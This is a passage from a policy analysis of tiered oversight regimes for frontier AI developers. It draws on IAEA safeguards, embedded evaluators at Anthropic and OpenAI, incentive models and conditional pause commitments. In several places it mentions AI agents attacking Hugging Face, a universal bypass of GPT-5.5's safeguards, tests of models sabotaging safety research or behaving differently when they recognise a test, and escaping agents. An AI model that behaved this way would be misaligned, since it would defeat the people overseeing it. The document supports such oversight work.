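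This is encouraging for a regime with a strict upper level, but the experiment's design removed the hardest problem for AI developers, which is keeping the strict group's benefits from outsiders. Each pot paid out only to its own group, so people in the lax group got nothing from the strict group's contributions. If the strict group's pot had been shared with everyone, people in the lax group would have had much less reason to switch.

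### What an AI regime could reserve

A regime for AI developers would need benefits that work like those separate pots. The five most natural candidates each depend on someone being able to withhold the benefit from C.

| Benefit | Who can withhold it | How C could manage without it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal certainty | Legislatures and regulators | Show compliance in some other way |
| Market access | Governments and corporate buyers | Sell to other customers |
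| Computing power | Chip makers, cloud companies, governments | Build its own data centres or rent abroad |
| Threat information | The members that have it | Learn of threats from suppliers or the press |
| A public label | Whoever owns the label | Advertise its safety in its own words |

Only the state can grant legal certainty, so it can withhold this benefit completely, and developers that set up a regime without government involvement can't offer it. Signatories of the EU's code of practice for AI, for instance, have a simpler way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A legislature might also let a court treat A's audits as evidence of reasonable care if someone sued A for damages. The benefit is only as large as the legal trouble A would otherwise have, and it shouldn't protect A when its evaluators have missed something obvious.

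Governments can reserve contracts for companies at A's level, and banks and hospitals can ask for the same level from their suppliers. This matters to a developer that sells to large organisations, but hardly to one that gives its models away or earns its money from advertising. If other developers persuaded customers to refuse C's products, competition authorities might regard that as a boycott.

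Computing power would be the most effective thing to withhold from a developer that rents all of it. Withholding it would have less effect on Google, which designs its own chips and runs its own data centres. C might also rent from a provider in another country unless that country's government cooperated. Since a developer can't train a frontier model without computing power, a regime that could deny it to C would in effect be issuing licences, and would need a law granting it that power.

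Members would often be foolish to keep threat information to themselves. If A learns how thieves are breaking into AI companies and tells only B, the thieves can still use the same method on C. Urgent warnings should therefore go to everyone, including companies outside the regime. A and B could still keep for themselves things that take effort to produce, such as detailed incident analyses, shared testing tools and the time of experienced staff.

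The label is the cheapest of the five. Trademark law lets the label's owner stop C from using it, but the label must state the level. Delmas and Montes-Sancho recommend basing membership levels on performance and give the example of LEED, an American rating scheme for buildings. LEED awards certified, silver, gold and platinum ratings, so the owner of a barely adequate building can't pass it off as one of the best. Potoski and Prakash note that membership in general loses value when everyone has it, and this applies to a label too.

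Having a separate label for each level also gives companies with the top label a reason to watch each other and remove a member that cheats, because a scandal at one damages the others. If the whole regime had only one label, A would share that risk with C, whose conduct it can't observe.

### Joining and obeying

Reserved benefits may persuade a company to join, but they don't by themselves make it obey the rules. A simple model from August 2026 treats joining and obeying as separate decisions. In slightly different notation, let V be the value of membership and K the cost of following the rules. A company that secretly breaks them saves K and gains a further G, but spends H on hiding what it does. A sanction costs it F. The chance of a sanction is p for a company that cheats and q for an honest one that the inspectors wrongly accuse. The company then has three options:

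- join and obey, for V − K − qF;
- join and cheat, for V + G − H − pF;
- stay outside, for 0.

If inspectors catch cheats more often than they accuse the innocent, obeying is better for a company than cheating when the sanction F is greater than (G + K − H)/(p − q). Joining honestly is better than staying outside when F is less than (V − K)/q. The sanction therefore has to be large enough to deter cheating but small enough that honest companies don't stay away for fear of being wrongly accused. Better detection deters cheating without discouraging honest companies from joining, and fewer false accusations make both conditions easier to meet.

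V doesn't appear in the first condition because a cheat enjoys the benefits of membership as much as an honest member does. A more generous package would therefore attract more companies without making any of them more honest. The exception is a benefit that the regime can withdraw from a company it catches, since that loss becomes part of F. The regime can withdraw a label or a government contract, but not what A has already learned from shared research.

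The model's illustrative values are V = 0.48, K = 0.20, G = 0.35, H = 0.10, p = 0.50 and q = 0.06, in units that could be billions of euros. With these values, the sanction must lie between about 1.02 and 4.67 for a company to be better off joining and obeying. At a sanction of 1.46, a company is 0.19 better off obeying than cheating, and 0.19 better off joining than staying out. Halving either the sanction or the chance of catching a cheat would make cheating more profitable than obeying.

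Membership also becomes more valuable as others join. In the model, V is 0.8 times the share of frontier AI capacity that is inside the regime and credibly verified, so the value of 0.48 corresponds to a share of 60%. With the sanction at 1.46, joining is worthwhile only if that share is above 36%. The first companies would therefore be worse off for joining unless something else rewarded them. A government could do so by promising contracts to companies at A's level before any rival had signed up.

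The model considers one company making one decision. It assumes that the values don't affect each other and that each increase in coverage adds the same amount to the value of membership. With other starting values, either condition could fail first. The model's treatment of outsiders is a more serious limit for AI, because a company that stays outside gets 0 however many others join, whereas Kölliker's argument suggests that it may gain from the members' restraint.

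If an outsider instead gains 0.5 times the share of capacity inside the regime, it gets 0.30 when that share is 60%, while an honest member gets 0.19. An outsider would then gain by joining only once the share passed about 96%, and in practice the regime would never grow that far by attraction alone. Free benefits for outsiders reduce the incentive to join exactly as much as an equal cut in members' benefits would.

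In a regime with levels, A can also move down to a lower one. If the figures above describe A's level, A will stay there only if C's level is worth no more than 0.19 to A. The regime could reserve benefits for A's level and also make A's duties easier to fulfil, perhaps by having one team of evaluators do work that several regulators now request separately.

### The objection that reserved benefits protect incumbents

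The more valuable the reserved benefits are, the more they disadvantage companies without them, which may simply be small or new. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, raises this objection to the proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow frontier AI development and embed evaluators in the leading companies. The article argues that only wealthy, established companies could afford the regulation, and that a general slowdown would let them cut their enormous spending without fear of being overtaken by a more ambitious competitor.

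The article compares the proposal with two episodes in American business history. During the Great Depression, the president of General Electric promoted trade associations, for firms with at least 50 employees, that would keep prices high. Earlier, the railways had lobbied to make publishing their rates compulsory. Publication ended the secret discounts that had helped customers but undermined the railways' cartel.

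A rule may be necessary even if incumbents profit from it, and the article presents no evidence that evaluators have yet kept anyone out of the market. But the comparison with the railways identifies a real difficulty, because a system that lets one company verify that another has slowed down as promised would also help them restrict supply and raise prices. Evaluators can keep prices and sales plans out of their reports, but not the pace of development, because that is what a pacing agreement restricts. Any such agreement should therefore require approval from a public authority that is independent of the companies and able to end the agreement.

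The cost of compliance is easier to deal with. If a team of embedded evaluators cost $5 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on the team, and one with $20 million would spend 25%. A regime can avoid this burden on small developers with ordinary models by tying duties to model capability, so that they never need the team. That doesn't help a small developer whose models are as capable as A's. Exempting it would leave a dangerous model unchecked, so it may need money from a common fund.

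Developers that publish their models' weights cannot withdraw them later. If the upper level required a promise to withdraw dangerous models, these developers could never reach it, however careful they were. The American Conservative points out that Hugging Face used an open model to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents, after the safeguards on Anthropic's models stopped it from using those models. A regime could give developers of open models an equivalent duty, such as more extensive testing before publication. If no amount of testing made a model safe to publish, the developer would have to stay out of the upper level for that model, and the regime could at least explain why.

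Who decides on admission may matter more than how burdensome the duties are. In 1945 the US Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news agency owned by newspapers, because its rules let members obstruct their direct competitors' admission. A newspaper that couldn't join had no access to the agency's reports. The Court objected to newspapers using the arrangement to handicap their rivals, not to their sharing news. If A and B could vote on whether C reached their level, they would also be tempted to obstruct a rival, and better reserved benefits would strengthen that temptation. An AI regime could avoid this by publishing its conditions for each level, as the EU does for enhanced cooperation, and leaving the decision to a body in which no developer has a vote.

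## Inspecting members that accept different levels of scrutiny

Developers A, B and C make different promises, so each needs a different inspection. To confirm that A is keeping its conditional promise to slow down, an inspector has to follow its training runs for months. To find out whether B tested a model before release, an inspector needs the model, the test results and the release date. Anyone can check online whether C has published a safety policy.

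The core commitments are different, because A accepts them partly on the understanding that C accepts them too. If evaluators search A's records for unreported incidents but only ask C whether it had any, A learns nothing from C's clean record. Every member must therefore undergo the same minimum check on the core commitments. Higher levels can add to that check, but no level can replace it with a weaker one.

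The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected states under several kinds of agreement for more than fifty years. Its inspections, called safeguards, aim to detect whether a state is turning civil nuclear material into weapons. The IAEA limits its conclusion about each state to what its inspectors had the right to check, and AI evaluators could do the same.

### Who accepts which nuclear inspections

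Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), every member without nuclear weapons must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The state declares all its nuclear material and the design of every facility that holds it. Inspectors compare the state's accounts with what they count, weigh and sample, and rely on seals and cameras between visits. If the accounts match these measurements, the IAEA concludes that the declared material remained in peaceful activities.

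A state that chooses to accept an Additional Protocol must also describe its uranium mines, related research and factories for equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit other places to resolve a question, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of uranium. If the IAEA finds no sign of anything undeclared, it can conclude that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities.

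The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states and does not require them to accept inspections. Each has volunteered some civil facilities for inspection. The IAEA selects a few of these to inspect, and the state may later withdraw material from inspection. The American and British offers date from 1967, when West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. A could likewise complain that inspections put it at a disadvantage to C.

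India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their item-specific agreements, which foreign suppliers often insisted on, cover only listed facilities, material or equipment, so the IAEA's conclusion does not extend to their weapons programmes.

States with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of a comprehensive agreement. Under the original text, these states did not have to send an opening inventory or accept routine inspections, so the IAEA could not check that they had as little as they claimed. In 2005 the IAEA's board judged this a weakness and approved a stricter text. The agency no longer draws any conclusion for states that still have the original text. There were 15 of them at the end of 2024. By 30 June 2025, 86 states had protocols with the revised text, according to a later IAEA document.

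The table below takes the IAEA's conclusions for 2024 from a table by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, and adds what inspectors are allowed to see. The first two rows include states with small quantities protocols.

| Arrangement | States | What inspectors may see | What the IAEA concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 137 | Declared material, and other places at short notice | All material in peaceful use (75 states); declared material in peaceful use (61); nothing (1) |
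| Comprehensive agreement only | 45 | Declared material and facilities | Declared material in peaceful use (31); nothing (14) |
| Voluntary offer | 5 | Facilities the IAEA selects from those offered | Material in 10 selected facilities in peaceful use, or withdrawn as the agreements allow |
| Item-specific agreement | 3 | Listed items | Listed items in peaceful use |
| No agreement, though the NPT requires one | 3 | Nothing | Nothing |

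Only 75 of the 137 states in the first row received the widest conclusion. The IAEA was still evaluating whether another 61 had undeclared material or activities. An AI regime would face the same delay. A developer that admits embedded evaluators in January has accepted a high level of scrutiny, but its evaluators may have little to certify until much later in the year.

As of 30 June 2025, the IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force and 144 with Additional Protocols. Of those 144, 138 also had comprehensive agreements. Other counts differ slightly. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists four states without a comprehensive agreement at the end of 2024, because it includes South Sudan, which has not joined the NPT.

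### What Iraq had not declared

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted a comprehensive safeguards agreement. During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, checked the declared reactor fuel and reported none missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA far wider rights in Iraq. Inspectors then discovered that Iraq had been trying for years to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that Iraq had not declared and inspectors had never entered.

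The IAEA had been right about the declared fuel, but its inspections could not show that Iraq had no weapons programme. In principle, the agency could already demand a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it needed grounds for suspicion, and visits to declared buildings seldom produced any. When it demanded such an inspection in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

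The IAEA's board approved the model Additional Protocol in 1997. Inspectors now visit undeclared places often enough that a request to visit one no longer implies an accusation. Polit-X (2025) includes an EU statement that calls additional protocols "indispensable" for credible assurance about undeclared material. States can still decline them, and Brazil, which enriches uranium, has not accepted one.

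Developer C could repeat Iraq's omission by declaring three models and leaving out a fourth that only its own staff use. The minimum check for the core should therefore have some chance of finding an undeclared model. C could list every model above a certain capability, including internal ones, and an evaluator could compare the list with what cloud suppliers report about C's large training runs. C's employees would need a confidential way to reach the evaluator. If something didn't match, the evaluator could ask for particular logs or interviews.

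This is far less than A accepts, but more than C's present policy offers. C might argue that its models are too weak to matter and ask for an exemption. The original small quantities protocol shows the danger of granting an exemption on C's word alone, so an evaluator should first test C's strongest model.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Testing only a finished AI model can miss as much as inspecting only declared buildings. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A model can cause harm inside the company long before release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. According to Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, no test of a finished model could have caught the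 July attack on Hugging Face, which arose earlier in development.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed embedded evaluators as the first part of a wider plan to slow AI development, and committed Anthropic to them without waiting for its rivals. The evaluators would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished models. Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter also cites supportive posts by Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but these posts do not show that their companies have appointed evaluators.

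On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

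Anthropic is building a three-tier system for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact parts of their reports and they may publicly challenge the redactions. The highest tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator in it. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

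OpenAI's terms are narrower. Apollo can examine code, data and intermediate versions of models, but only for agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Transluce will get access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the unedited reasoning they produce before answering. It can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce itself describes this as "not comparable" to employee-like access, so its pilot does not fulfil Altman's promise.

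METR has already published a report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research. SecureBio has published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report.

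OpenAI's pilots will take longer to produce anything. Transluce planned to start in early December. Apollo Research gave no starting date, but in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) it promises public reports that will explain the limits on its work.

### How independent the evaluators are

The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter set conditions under five headings, and the appointments so far meet them unevenly.

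**Independence.** The letter rules out company ownership and payment by results, and asks that evaluators control what they write, disclose conflicts of interest and have no other significant business with the company. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic appointed in September, would fail the last condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. On its own page, Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture earns around $70 billion a year, so it could pass that test. Reuters reports that Anthropic's evaluators other than METR have more limited access and publication rights, so Accenture's conflict matters less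 than the same conflict would at METR.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. The disclosure supports the claim about social ties, but it doesn't show that they changed any of METR's findings.

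Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, and the supervisor can order changes. A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic agreed not to veto METR's findings. This answers part of the objection, though Anthropic still chooses its evaluators and could end the arrangement, which is voluntary.

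Money is less of a problem in Transluce's pilot. Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Goodfire, an evaluator that studies the internal workings of models, looks more like a contractor. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI describes its own researchers as the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work. thezvi also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

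The signatories want evaluators to be free to say where they disagree with each other or with company staff. OpenAI's four assessors will rarely disagree with each other because each assesses a different subject. Apollo, for example, assesses whether models might secretly work against their developers. Having two teams assess the same claim separately would be more informative.

**Transparency.** Evaluators should publish their findings, disclose their methods, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI declined. It can also take concerns to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its unredacted report. But Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though outsiders have no other way to learn about them. The difficult rule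 for Apollo is that it can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

The letter asks for safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report, but it says less about the employees who talk to evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators could lose information even if the dismissals were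 justified.

METR's terms at Anthropic come close to the privileged access the letter asks for, except on the models' architecture. OpenAI approves the members of Transluce's team and the employees whom Apollo may meet. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has too much control over what its assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' own statements confirm the main restrictions.

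Even generous access is of limited use to a small team. Two METR researchers and a colleague from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had worse judgment than human researchers.

### What an inspector could certify about A, B and C

The IAEA's practice suggests that evaluators of AI developers should state in each certificate what they had the right to see, and draw no conclusions about the rest.

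| Developer | Evidence beyond the minimum check | What an inspector could certify | What nobody should infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Training, internal use, staff and records over time | A kept its safety commitments in the areas examined, and evaluators found no sign there of anything undeclared | That A's models are safe, or that the evaluators missed nothing |
| B | Models shortly before release, and incident reports | A named version gave certain results in certain tests | That the released version is identical, or that B's internal models are safe |
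| C | A published policy | C published its policy, and the minimum check found no breach of the core | That C follows the rest of its policy |

B's certificate needs the most careful wording. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, after six hours of expert work, found a way around them that worked universally. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final configuration. An inspector in that position could certify that the earlier version had failed, but would have only OpenAI's word that the repair worked.

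Results from the same test may not be comparable either, if inspectors have more access to some models than to others. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026) placed four models in a simulated AI laboratory and looked for signs that they would sabotage safety research. The researchers could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5. When a model behaves well but its reasoning is hidden, it is harder to tell whether the model realised it was being tested. A regime that ranks both kinds of result together should state which models' reasoning the inspectors could read.

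An evaluator can also review documents without running any tests. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) used redacted and unredacted drafts to assess Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed very little risk of sabotage. A similar review of C's policy could find gaps in its reasoning, but would depend heavily on C answering questions honestly.

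A's certificate also has limits. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative about other settings. An embedded team can examine more settings, but it cannot examine every use that customers will find for a model.

Accepting a low level of scrutiny is not evidence of misconduct. The IAEA drew no conclusion for the 15 states with the original small quantities protocol, but it did not accuse any of them of hiding a weapons programme. If C's evaluators cannot check something, the certificate should likewise leave the question open.

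### Trade secrets

Some of the information that evaluators most need would also help a competitor. A record of how a developer trained a model may reveal both why the model misbehaves and how to build a better one. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because the companies feared leaks. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic later became more flexible.

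METR's November assessment shows a drawback of the compromise. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could describe every important redaction in general terms, so readers know what kinds of evidence are missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of what that evidence shows.

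The fear of leaks has some basis. In August 2026 METR disclosed two notable security incidents of its own from that year. In one, attackers stole a key for access to public models. An evaluator that works inside several companies would be an attractive target. Its staff could also unintentionally carry knowledge from one developer to another. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include cooling-off periods.

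Redacting a published report need not weaken the inspection, because the evaluators have still seen the evidence. If a developer withholds evidence from the evaluators, the certificate must cover less. The Additional Protocol lets a state shield commercial secrets during a visit, but inspectors must still be able to confirm that the place contains nothing undeclared. An AI regime could apply the same test. If A wants to hide part of a training method, it should offer another way to answer the evaluators' question, or the certificate should record that the question remains open. The unredacted report could go to a body that no developer controls, so that someone other than A and its evaluators can judge whether a redaction was justified.

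Whether to delay publication also depends on the finding. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published principles in September 2026 asking assessors to allow time for problems to be fixed before publishing them. A short delay is sensible when a report describes a security hole that thieves could use. It makes less sense when a report finds that the company broke its own rules, because publishing that finding does not make the problem easier to exploit.

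### Why the most open developer can look worst

Evaluators find more faults where they can see more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that company A has 4 serious faults and its embedded evaluators have a 75% chance of finding each one. Company C has 20, but outsiders have only a 5% chance of finding each one. On average, the public hears of three faults at A and one at C. If the discoveries are independent, there is a 36% chance that outsiders find nothing at C. A newspaper that ranked the two companies by known faults would put them in the wrong order.

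A state that accepts more inspection can expose more evidence against itself. In 2019 and 2020, the IAEA visited three undeclared places in Iran and found man-made uranium particles at each. It had access under an Additional Protocol, which Iran was applying without having ratified it. The agency would have had much more trouble obtaining those samples if Iran had accepted visits only to declared sites.

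METR's report on Anthropic had a milder effect. Boise State Public Radio writes that the report raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI without human help. Anthropic became associated with those concerns because it had let METR investigate. The report can't show whether AI development is accelerating more or less at a company that METR hasn't examined in the same way.

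If A expects this kind of publicity, it has a reason to move down to B's level, where evaluators would find less. A regime can reduce this problem by publishing the level of access evaluators had beside each finding, and by comparing members only on the minimum check that all of them undergo. It can also record how each fault was found and how quickly the developer fixed it. A would then get credit for finding and fixing its faults, and C's certificate would show how little anyone had been able to examine.

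A should not use these measures as an excuse. Serious faults are just as dangerous when embedded evaluators find them, and A may be tempted to blame every bad finding on its openness. Evaluators should therefore judge how serious each fault is and whether A acted on it, regardless of how many faults its rivals may be hiding.

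## Commitments that depend on what others do, and moves between levels

A conditional commitment takes effect or lapses depending on what other developers do. Developer A's promise to slow down if its main rivals do the same is an example. Such conditions make it less risky for A to accept a demanding level of participation, but they also let developers B and C influence how much A does.

### Three kinds of condition

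A start condition brings a promise into force once enough others have joined. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals could take effect only after at least eleven states, together accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so eleven small countries could not have started it by themselves. An AI regime could similarly take effect only once its members held two thirds of the computing power used for frontier models.

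Carelessly worded conditional commitments can produce a deadlock. If A will slow down only after B has, and B only after A has, neither will slow down. It is safer to have the commitments take effect once enough parties have signed, with everyone's duties starting on the same day.

With a trigger, a promise takes effect only when a test finds something dangerous. Signing demands little at first, because nobody has to stop until a model fails. But if one failure obliges every developer to stop, each developer's chance of having to stop depends on the others' models as well as its own. If developers A, B and C each have an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is 27%. If C's chance is 40% instead, the figure rises to 51%.

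A lapse clause ends a promise if a rival does not follow. A might slow down in January and speed up again in April unless B has slowed down by then. This limits A's losses only if A can tell whether B has slowed down. In the earlier example of two developers, each scored 3 if both slowed down, 1 if both raced and 4 if it raced alone. Suppose B secretly races, and A notices after a fraction t of the agreed period and starts racing too. B then averages 4t + (1 − t), or 1 + 3t, which is more than 3 once t exceeds two thirds. In a twelve-month pact, A would have to detect the cheating within eight months to make it unprofitable. If a few months' lead could win B the whole market, A would have to be much quicker.

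### Four ways to pause together

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes testing each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop a biological weapon, and pausing work if a model fails. The developer of a failed model stops training and deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and holds back related research. Other developers are told and pause their own similar models. The first developer then contains the failed model, studies why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

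The scheme does not specify how dangerous a model must be to fail or which other models count as similar. Developers would probably argue most about these two points, since a narrow definition of "similar" could exempt every developer except the one whose model failed.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which would ask different things of A, B and C.

| Version | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
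|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | Publishes its test results and decides for itself whether to pause | Does the same with its pre-release tests | Faces calls to test and pause, but has promised nothing |
| Mutual agreement | Signs a contract to pause when any signatory's model fails | Signs the same contract, and must test before its usual pre-release stage | Signs the same contract, and must hire outside testers for the first time |
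| Shared auditor | Lets one auditor test all its frontier models and decide when work resumes | Must also open models it has not released | Must give the auditor access that it now gives nobody |
| Law | Must test, pause and wait for a regulator's permission to resume | Has the same duties | Has the same duties, even if it never joined the regime |

Public pressure is closest to current practice. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the leaders of both companies pointed to their own decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of safety standards. Those pauses did not oblige anyone else to pause. Alaga and Schuett rank the public pressure version last because nobody enforces it and developers can choose tests that their models will pass.

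A mutual agreement adds penalties, but courts seldom force a company to perform a contract when it could pay damages instead. If a six-month pause would cost developer B $1 billion and the penalty is $100 million, B will be tempted to pay the penalty and skip the pause. Penalties would therefore have to rise with a developer's revenue.

Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor particularly promising, since every developer would face the same tests and the auditor could see whether each had really paused. They admit that developers may not trust one organisation with so much power. Using several auditors would ease that worry, but a developer that had fallen behind might then look for an auditor willing to trigger a pause so that it could catch up. A leading developer could also dishonestly trigger a pause to delay its competitors.

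A law would be the most reliable version, though it would be slow to pass and open to lobbying. Tam noted in *United States* in November 2026 that several bills in Congress would create ways to suspend dangerous AI systems, but none had become law. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but neither duty requires them to stop.

All four versions share a weakness that matters for a regime with levels. When C's model fails, C falls behind A and B if it pauses alone but keeps its place if everyone pauses, so shared pauses give it less to lose from failing. Alaga and Schuett expect the prospect of shared pauses to make developers invest in safety and share what they learn. That is plausible for A, which would want C's models to pass, but less so for C. A regime could correct the weakness by letting A and B resume as soon as an auditor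 clears their own models, and by charging C for the investigation.

### What companies promise if their rivals are careless

Anthropic's pledge to pause did not originally depend on what its rivals did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that pledge and added an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

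The reasoning and the commitments appear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while careless rivals went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now makes three promises:

- If it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
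- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.
- If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

These promises don't cover the case in which Anthropic has close competitors and at least one of them is careless, which is also when A most needs a common rule for C. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in circumstances they don't cover, but it would have no duty to.

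The threshold for "highly capable" is demanding. It is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. In autumn 2026, METR estimated roughly a doubling, though its baseline may differ from the policy's. The clauses could therefore become relevant soon, but Anthropic decides how far ahead it is and whether the threshold has been crossed.

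An Anthropic insider who pushed for the change defended it in a post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The post points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause even if others did not. One comment on the post objects that the old text read as unconditional, so the change is "massive". Both points can be true, because Anthropic was never legally bound, but the old policy required it to publish a revision before it could go ahead without adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it may only have to conclude that a condition has not been met.

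Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, is vaguer. It presents its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, and Google's adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

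### Whether such clauses protect the core

The argument for these clauses is that without them, a careful developer might promise nothing, or make a promise it later abandons. If the developer states its conditions in advance, everyone at least knows when the promise will hold. A clause that requires a developer to match the best precautions among its rivals can even raise standards.

Clauses that let a developer do less when a rival does less are more dangerous. If any rival's carelessness can trigger them, the least careful developer in the world, even if it is outside the regime, can release every developer that has such a clause. Developer A may also relax because B has, and B because C has. Each developer would also judge whether its own excuse is valid, often with poor evidence about a rival's private conduct.

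Whether a lapse clause is reasonable depends on what A's effort still achieves when C makes none. In the earlier example of escaping agents, the combined yearly chance of an escape was 22.4%, mostly because of C. If A responded by letting its own risk rise from 1% to C's 20%, the combined chance would reach 37.3%. A's duties to contain its agents and report incidents remain useful whatever C does, so they should not lapse.

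Commitments about pace are different because A's restraint depends on C's for most of its effect. If A slows down and C takes the lead, the world may get the same dangerous capability a little later from a less careful company. A lapse clause is therefore reasonable for these commitments.

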